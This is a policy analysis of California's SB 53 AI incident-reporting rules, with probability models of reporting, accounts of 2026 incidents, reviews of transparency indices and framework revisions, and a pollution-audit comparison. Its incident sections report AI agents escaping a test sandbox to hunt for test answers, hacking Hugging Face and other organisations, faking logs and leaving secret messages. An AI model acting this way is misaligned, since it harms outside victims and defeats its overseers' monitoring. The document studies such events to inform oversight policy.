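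The catastrophic-risk category is harder to interpret. SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The natural reading is that the risk has materialised only when harm on that scale occurs, though a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm from the same kind of event is enough.

Only the deception category can produce a report before anyone is harmed. It also requires the most judgement, because the developer has to decide whether its own model's behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

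A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because both deadlines run from discovery, a company that first notices an April incident on 20 September would normally have until 5 October to report it, and a company that never looks for incidents may never face a deadline.

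SB 53 doesn't define discovery of an incident. It could mean when a monitoring system raises an alert, or weeks later when staff conclude that the event meets the legal definition. The law lets developers amend a report after filing it, so an unfinished investigation is a weak reason to delay filing.

The state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form doesn't have to ask when the developer discovered the incident, so the office may be unable to tell from a report whether the developer filed it on time. Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so, up to $1 million.

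### From an incident to a report

The office hears about an incident from the developer only if staff detect it, class it as reportable and then file the report. The probability of a report is the product of three probabilities:

*P(report) = P(detected) × P(classed as reportable, if detected) × P(filed, if classed as reportable)*

Suppose Company B, the riskier of the two invented companies compared earlier, has 10 incidents in a year. Its staff detect 60% of them, class half of those as reportable, and file reports on 90% of that half. Each incident therefore has a 27% chance of producing a report (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9), and the office should expect 2.7 reports.

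Company A has only 4 incidents. It detects 94% of them, classes 90% of the detected incidents as reportable, and files reports on 95% of those it classes as reportable, so each incident has about an 80% chance of producing a report. The office should expect 3.2 reports from Company A, so the safer company files more reports.

An official who ranked companies by their number of reports would investigate the wrong one. She could also mistake better monitoring for growing danger. If Company B improved its monitoring and detected 90% of its incidents, its expected reports would rise from 2.7 to about 4 a year, even though its models had become no more dangerous.

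Silence can even be bad news. If each incident is reported independently, with the chance given above, Company B has a 4.3% chance of filing nothing all year, and Company A has a 0.16% chance. If a fifth of companies were like B and the rest like A, a year of silence should raise the official's estimate of the chance that a company is like B from 20% to 87%.

That conclusion depends on her knowing that every company has incidents. Some companies may have none, and they would be silent too. The conclusion also depends on the legal definition of a reportable incident. If the definition excludes every incident that happens, the probability that staff class an incident as reportable is zero at every company. All of them then stay silent, and she learns nothing from their silence.

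### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

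Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July and the company discovered its own role on 20 July. *AI Briefing*, a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that OpenAI made that role public on 21 July.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, described the results to California legislators at a hearing on 10 August (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests run by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the partner had left a connection open. The real organisations' names closely resembled those of the tests' fictional targets.

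Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to another incident, the hijacking of a German website in May. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its Gemini model had been involved in an incident in May. The Australian government learned on 10 September of an incident at the country's Medicare portal 84 days earlier.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer's discovery | First disclosure | Plainly covered by SB 53? |
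|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July | No, but the deception category is arguable |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI agents and a German website | May | Unclear | 4 September, by Reuters | No |
| Google's Gemini | May | By September | September, by the press; Google then confirmed it | Unclear |
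| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the Australian government | Unclear |

The Hugging Face breach is the hardest to classify. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Mission Local reported that METR's outside investigation, published in late August, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring.

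SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the deception category, and it covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower than that.

The exclusion would better fit a test in which researchers deliberately tempted a model to deceive them. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the episode was roughly that on a smaller scale.

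Before this evidence was public, Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. John Lindsay of OpenAI, who stressed that he was not a policy expert, declined there to give a firm legal classification until the company had finished its investigation. OpenAI had known about its role for 21 days by then, so a report would already have been overdue if the incident was reportable.

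SB 53 is less likely to cover Anthropic's breaches. Guru's account doesn't suggest that the models deceived Anthropic, and she told legislators that one of the models was not a frontier model. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

Even if the law had covered these breaches, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline. It searched its logs because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and published its findings nine days later. The earliest intrusion happened in April, but the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic found it.

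Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the German incident either. Whether it covered the Gemini and Medicare incidents depends on whether anyone was injured and whether a model deceived its developer. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case does not by itself show that anyone missed a deadline, because the reporting period starts at discovery. SB 53 wouldn't have required the developer to tell the Australian government unless the 24-hour rule applied, since ordinary incident reports go to California.

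In at least three of the five cases, someone other than the developer made the incident public first. Anthropic announced its own incidents, but it had looked for breaches because OpenAI disclosed one, which Hugging Face had already announced. If Hugging Face had missed that breach, the public might not have learned of OpenAI's or Anthropic's incidents in July.

That month, KQED warned that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, did not mean they had no similar events. By 10 August, Snow had described an incident at Meta, and Google later confirmed the Gemini incident from May. Anyone reassured by either company's silence in July would have been wrong about Google and possibly about Meta.

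### What the state has received

Nobody has published a count of the incident reports filed with the Office of Emergency Services. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come through the state's portal. He gave no number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold.

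Snow also acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures rather than reports required by law. His office had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, and thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce.

Cal OES's web page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains that developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, but it doesn't give the number filed. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't count them.

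From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers have filed nothing, the office could truthfully list zero incidents in its first report, even though AI agents broke into several companies that year.

The office could make a count of zero less misleading by explaining how it interprets the definition of an incident and listing publicly known incidents that it judged to fall outside it. If there are a few reports, a breakdown by category and by how long each incident took to discover would be more useful than a total. But with only two or three reports, readers might guess which company filed each one, so the office may have to leave out much of this detail.

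### The case for a narrow definition

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible because an emergency agency needs to notice a report about a possible mass-casualty event immediately, and is less likely to if the report arrives among hundreds of trivial ones.

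If a broad rule had required Anthropic to report just 1% of the 141,000 test runs in its log search, the company would have filed 1,410 reports, and the office would have had to find the three real breaches among them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the way incident information is sorted is one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Each report also takes time, because engineers have to reconstruct what happened and lawyers have to check what the company admits. Companies may report everything to avoid penalties, much as food companies listed sesame on more labels. A large store of reports about security weaknesses would be valuable to hackers.

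Broad reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. Because SB 53's deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid them by keeping fewer logs or reviewing them less often. The more kinds of incident the law covers, the more a company gains by doing this. Anthropic searched its logs voluntarily, and a rule that required a legal filing for every finding might discourage other companies from doing the same.

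Other laws can deal with incidents that fall below SB 53's threshold. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), even though the Office of Emergency Services had not considered the Hugging Face breach reportable. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the Attorney General has to know about an incident before suing over it.

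### The case for including near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Snow testified that the company saw similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack but failed to fix the problem in time.

If SB 53 had covered near misses, a report on the May activity would have reached the state by 15 June, nearly four weeks before the breach. The office could have questioned OpenAI or warned other companies, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to shut the models down, because California has no such power. A state report from November proposes creating that power, but the Legislature would have to approve its recommendations, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains.

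Near misses also give a regulator more to learn from, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 4% chance. A regulator who hears only about catastrophes will usually hear nothing from either. If she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is careless, a year with no reported catastrophe should lower her estimate only to 19.5%.

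Suppose that 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe, at a steady rate and independently of one another. The careful developer should have about one near miss a year and the careless developer about four. A year without reports should lower the regulator's estimate to 1.2% if she hears about every near miss, but only to 10% if she hears about 27% of them, the reporting rate at Company B.

The weak point in this argument is the assumed link between near misses and catastrophes, since nobody has established a ratio between the two for AI. A company whose models often get out of test environments might never come close to a disaster, while another with few recorded near misses might have one very dangerous model. A count of near misses is therefore better evidence of how well a company controls its models than of how likely a catastrophe is.

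California may soon widen its definition of a reportable incident. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The November recommendations would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

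The shorter deadline would matter less than the wider definition. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, the day after the company's public announcement. Under the present definition, as officials read it, OpenAI would not have had to file a report.

A wider definition would work best if it relied on facts rather than on the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk. For example, it could cover any case in which a model gains access to someone else's computer system without permission. This would include the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions, but exclude most of the odd behaviour that testers see every day.

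Suppose that, under such a rule, both invented companies correctly classed 95% of the incidents they detected as reportable. Company B's expected number of reports would rise from 2.7 to 5.1, and Company A's from 3.2 to 3.4. The riskier company would then file more reports, so the official could learn something from the totals.

For less serious events, such as a model trying and failing to leave a test environment, developers could send quarterly counts with details of only the worst few. The European code of practice already varies its reporting deadlines with severity, according to CSIS. Counts would spare the office 1,410 separate reports while still showing whether such attempts were becoming more common. The official would also need to know how many runs the company had checked, since three breaches in 141,000 runs is a far lower rate than three in 1,000.

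Whatever the definition of an incident, a developer can't report one it never notices, and Company B misses four in ten. But the regulator can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing developers' reports with victims' reports. If ten victims reported intrusions by one company's models, and the company had independently reported six of those intrusions, it would probably be reporting about 60% of the incidents that victims can detect. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to review them, as it does with developers' reports.

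## Tests that outsiders can run on published reports

Anyone can read the system cards and safety frameworks that developers publish, though outsiders can't see the summaries in California's confidential channel. Researchers have counted what the published documents contain and tracked how they change. Readers can also check whether a developer's conclusions differ from one model to the next, and whether it warned in past reports of what later went wrong. A regulator with a few analysts could do all of this without asking a developer for anything.

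### Counting what a document contains

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on a checklist of 100 items, giving one point for each item a company disclosed about its main model. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports. Seven sent one, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and each company could then contest its marks. These exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into the process.

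The average score in 2025 was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of the fall may come from changes to the checklist, because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored a partly different group of companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

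The companies scored lower on disclosing risks than on most practical matters. They earned 32% of the available points for risks, compared with 69% for explaining how they release and update their models. Only four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

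A low score on these items shows a regulator which questions the documents leave open. A high total is much less useful. IBM got 95 points, the most in the index's three editions, and xAI got 14. But 34 of the 100 items concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, and only ten concern its risks and built-in safeguards, so the totals would hardly help a regulator work out which company's model could help someone build a weapon.

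*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover only severe risks and are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

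These marks are low partly because the researchers chose an ambitious standard. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

A completeness score is informative about risk only if dangerous companies find the checklist harder to fill in than safe ones do. That is plausible for some items, such as test results. A company with alarming results has a reason not to publish them, so a blank could be a bad sign. It is much less plausible for a description of how the company decides whether to release a model, because a reckless company can write one as easily as a careful company can. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on that criterion.

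Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a safe company and a dangerous one could get the same score. For example, a company could earn full marks for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also earn them for promising an outside audit, even if the auditors it hires lack the necessary expertise.

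A company may also fail to keep its written commitments. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitments to disclose risks to the public, one of the highest marks on that criterion. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

Scores also depend heavily on who writes the checklist. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used votes from three AI models to judge whether public documents addressed a set of subjects in detail, in passing or not at all. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, among the best providers, whereas Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100. The two projects covered different subjects and different sets of models, so both figures could be right, but a company could quote whichever it preferred.

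### Tracking changes to a safety framework

Developers can change their own thresholds, so a reader comparing this year's report with last year's needs to know whether the safety framework has changed. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Europe's code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule without identifying every commitment it altered.

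*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would miss by relying on a company's own account of how it revised its framework, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected all but three of the known public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. The analysis covers 710 commitments, which are statements of what a company will or may do. They come from twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from the seven companies that had published at least two.

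A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what must follow from a result. Zhu then asks what someone who had read only the company's account would know about that change:

- It is *announced* if the reader would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.
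- It is *partly announced* if the account names the commitment or its general class, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- It is *silent* if the account doesn't identify even the class.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number that the company partly announced, then:

*strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M*

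*lenient rate = S ÷ M*

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The silent rate is 64% if partly announced changes count as silent (the strict rate) and 30% if they count as announced (the lenient rate). A change is partly announced if, for example, a company writes in its changelog that it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive but doesn't specify which ones.

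Zhu gives an example of a threshold that became less precise. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and the company gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In the next version, it dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", though it described the capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have met the old threshold, but the company could argue either way under the new wording, so a report that a model stayed below the threshold is now less informative.

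Developers could pass this test by making almost no silent changes and by disclosing weakened commitments as readily as strengthened ones. They did neither. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs.

Zhu considers two explanations for what changelogs leave out. The first is that the people who write them may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. The second fits the pattern better. Sociologists have found that organisations tend to display practices that look good and keep quiet about departures from them. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal anything.

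Companies also often weakened their commitments. Of just over 300 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations. That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. Some weakenings may have been sensible corrections to rules that didn't work.

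The headline rates depend on several other choices:

| Choice | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's main result: eight pairs, counted by commitment | 64% | 30% |
| Same pairs, counted by section of the framework | 49% | 20% |
| Adding xAI's four revisions, with every change counted as silent | 71% | 43% |

Zhu calculated the first two rows, and the third follows from the study's published counts. xAI did not explain its revisions, which contained 88 material changes, so Zhu assigns them no rate. A regulator who used the measure to rank companies would have to close this gap, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. The rates also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu scores those as zero, but Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision. By the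 strict measure, 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision were silent.

The study's main weakness is its coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Zhu had also written the rules and framed the hypothesis, and no other person coded the changes independently. The later checks also used only Claude models, even though 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions.

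Two of those models re-coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with the final codes on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Their agreement on announcements was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. The lenient rate is also questionable, because Zhu's rechecks moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced.

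On the same sample, though, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, close to the 58% under Zhu's codes. The broad finding that companies leave many changes out of their accounts probably holds, and Zhu has released the coding sheets so that others can check it. The exact percentages are less reliable. The data also can't show whether SB 53 has helped, because they include only three revisions from before the law took effect, with a strict rate of 60%, and five from afterwards, with a rate of 67%.

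When a company changes its safety framework without saying so, both versions are usually still public. A regulator can have software mark every difference in seconds, and then have a person decide which ones matter. She can learn from this whether to rely on the company's explanations, but not whether its models are dangerous. A company can explain a change openly and still drop a safety commitment. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic explained at length why it was removing its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

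### Whether conclusions change when models do

If a developer reached the same conclusion about every model it released, readers could predict the next report's conclusion without reading it. An outsider can test for this by listing a developer's conclusions on one question across successive models, alongside evidence the developer doesn't control. The reports look informative if the conclusions change when that evidence changes and otherwise stay the same.

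OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings have clearly changed from one report to another, though the reports may have other faults. In February 2026 the company treated a newly launched model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the next level up.

Anthropic's conclusions about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, have changed more gradually. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as "broadly well-aligned". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, and a commentary on that card, *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the risk rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".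 In September, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

| Model | Date | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Broadly well-aligned |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Very low alignment risk, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Low |

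A reader comparing conclusions has to check that they answer the same question. In its May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low given our current mitigations". That statement also covers chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, and it takes safeguards into account, so adding its "low" to the table would make the risk appear to fall in June and rise again in September.

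The table also shows that a label can leave out important information. Anthropic described the risk as "very low" for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 while stating that it had risen above that of earlier models. The comparison was more informative than the label. But readers can miss a large total increase if nobody combines the comparisons from successive reports. Suppose each new model is 20% riskier than the last, and each report truthfully describes the risk as slightly higher than before. After ten models, the risk would be about six times its original level.

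Comparing a new model with an earlier one can also repeat an error made in assessing the earlier model. Anthropic's case for Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall. This is a reasonable way to save work, but if Anthropic misjudged Fable 5, it may well have misjudged Opus 5 too. A regulator who counted the two conclusions as independent evidence would be too confident.

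A label that seldom changes can still be informative when it does. Suppose a developer writes "very low" for 95% of its safe models and 80% of its risky ones, and "low" for the rest. A regulator who starts with a 20% estimate that a model is risky should lower it only to 17.4% after reading "very low", but raise it to 50% after reading "low". If Anthropic's habits were anything like this, she would learn more from the September rating than from the June and July ratings combined, even though "low" sounds reassuring.

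That calculation assumes the label varies with risk, but it could vary with other things. Opus 5.5 may have behaved worse in tests than Opus 5, or it may have been better at evading controls, so the same behaviour would matter more. Anthropic may also have become more cautious. Less than two months earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests.

Outsiders could partly separate these explanations by looking at tests that Anthropic ran in the same way on both models. If the scores got worse, the rating probably rose because the model behaved worse. If they didn't, and the card described no new ability to evade controls, the company had probably changed its standards or its interpretation of the evidence. The higher rating may still be correct, but it would also apply to the older model, whose rating Anthropic ought then to raise.

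The same doubt applies to OpenAI. It rated Astra as Critical seven weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a regulator who followed the news already had reason to think that the company's models were dangerously good at hacking. If developers raise their ratings only after an embarrassing event, their reports will mostly repeat what is already public. OpenAI's February rating is evidence against that pattern, because it came before any of the year's known incidents.

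An alarming rating is usually more credible than a reassuring one, since it tends to bring heavier safeguards and unwelcome attention. Cybersecurity may be a partial exception, because a rating of Critical also shows how capable a model is, which will impress some customers and investors. A high misalignment rating is unlikely to attract buyers, because it means the model might disobey them. A rise in that rating is therefore better evidence of candour, although a company could move from "very low" to "low" without changing any of its plans.

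This test is limited by the small number of reports. A developer publishes only a few system cards a year, and meanwhile its models become more capable, its staff learn more and public attention grows. With four ratings in a series, nearly anything that grew over the year will appear to explain them. An outside measure that fell for one model would be more informative, because if the rating fell too, a general upward trend could not explain the drop.

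### Checking reports against later events

A reader can also take each serious incident, find the last report the developer published on the model beforehand, and record whether that report warned of anything similar. This test comes closest to measuring the false reassurance rate, because it starts from cases where something went wrong.

To test whether reports predict incidents, the reader should decide what counts as a warning before looking at them, because with hindsight "the model may sometimes act in unexpected ways" seems to predict almost any accident. The reader should also check the reports on models that had no incident. Suppose eight in ten reports on models that had incidents included a warning about unauthorised access. If eight in ten reports on the other models did too, the warning carried no information. If only two in ten did, its likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise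 a regulator's estimate of the chance of an incident from 20% to 50%.

Developers' published warnings about what their models could do look accurate. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved models breaking into other people's computers, and developers had warned that their models could do this. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity five months before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos because of its reported ability to find software flaws.

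The closest thing to a warning that the models might attack without permission came in June, when METR, an outside evaluator working with OpenAI's cooperation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests unusually often. METR did not predict an attack on an outside company, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later were also trying to cheat on a test.

Anthropic's record on this question is harder to judge. On 24 July it published the Opus 5 card, which cited the "very low" rating for Fable 5. Six days later it announced the three break-ins, which involved other models.

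| Earlier statement | Later event | Did it warn of the event? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity (February) | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Yes, about the ability to hack. The rating doesn't cover willingness |
| METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploits bugs in tests (June) | The same breach | Partly. The behaviour was similar but stayed inside the test |
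| Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as very low (June and July) | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by other models (30 July) | No, but the models may have made a mistake and not disobeyed |

Anthropic could defend the rating by arguing that the models had mistaken real organisations for the tests' fictional targets, and so were doing their assigned task. A critic could reply that a model which attacks real organisations without noticing is dangerous whatever its aims. Both could be right, because the rating concerned misalignment. Anthropic never promised that the models wouldn't break into anyone's systems, though a regulator could have read "very low alignment risk" that way.

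Many incidents can't be included in the comparison. A model that escapes before its release may not have a system card, and a less powerful model, such as one of those in Anthropic's break-ins, may not have one either. Readers also need to know exactly which version was involved, because a notice that names only "Gemini" could refer to several models, each with its own card.

Even if developers had a perfect record in a small sample, their true rate of false reassurance could be substantial. Suppose a reader found 20 independent cases of serious risk, and the developers had given a warning in every one. The observed false reassurance rate would be zero. But if the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no reassuring report in 20 cases is (1 − *r*)^20. That chance is 12% at a true rate of 10%, and falls to 5% at a true rate of about 14%. At the 95% confidence level, the reader can therefore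 rule out only rates above about 14%.

The table gives the same limit for other numbers of cases. The last column shows how far a reassuring report should lower a regulator's estimate from 20%, assuming the true rate is at the limit and developers with safe models always send reassuring reports.

| Serious-risk cases, all with a warning | Highest true rate that fits the record (95% confidence) | Estimate after a reassuring report |
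|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 14% | 3.4% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.2% |

Independent cases are scarce. At least two of the 2026 incidents involved OpenAI's agents, and the same staff may have written the reports on all the models concerned, using the same tests and framework. If those tests failed to detect a danger, several reports would have missed it for the same reason, and a reader who counted each report separately would be counting one failure several times.

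The count also leaves out serious risks that never cause visible harm. A dangerous model might go a year without anyone misusing it, and its reassuring report would look accurate. If one in ten seriously risky models led to a publicly known incident, it would take about 590 such models to produce the 59 cases in the last row.

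## What happened in other industries that reported on themselves

AI regulators have too few confirmed dangers to work out how often reassuring reports are wrong. Regulators of factories, banks and city air are better placed, because they have thousands of reports on things that somebody later measured independently.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The auditor visits in three different seasons and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, though the other rules look strict. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files an inaccurate report can lose the right to work as an auditor.

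*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to make audits of polluting plants more reliable. Before it began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a cursory review.

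The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
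- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reports with independent measurements under both systems.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

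Auditors had apparently invented many of the readings, choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They seem to have done this even for very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a reading that just passed was cheaper than documenting an excellent one. The regulator therefore received much the same numbers for clean and dirty plants, so even a report made up entirely of figures can fail to distinguish good performers from bad ones.

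Across all pollutants, 44.3% of the engineers' readings under the old system were over the limit, compared with about 15.5% of the auditors' readings. The auditors must therefore have passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, or more if they also failed some clean ones. This percentage is the false reassurance rate. The table shows the same calculation for the new system.

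| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Lowest possible false reassurance rate | 65% | 14% |
| Lowest possible share of passing reports that were wrong | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, a passing report should have lowered the regulator's estimate of the probability that a reading was over the limit from 44% to 34% at best. Under the new system, it could lower that estimate from 38.5% to 8%.

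In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. The increase therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

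Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was slightly above the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it started. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately, so something else may have changed at the same time.

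Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. Plants could still look for a lenient auditor if auditors were not randomly assigned. A government that adopted only central payment could not cite the experiment as evidence that central payment alone would work.

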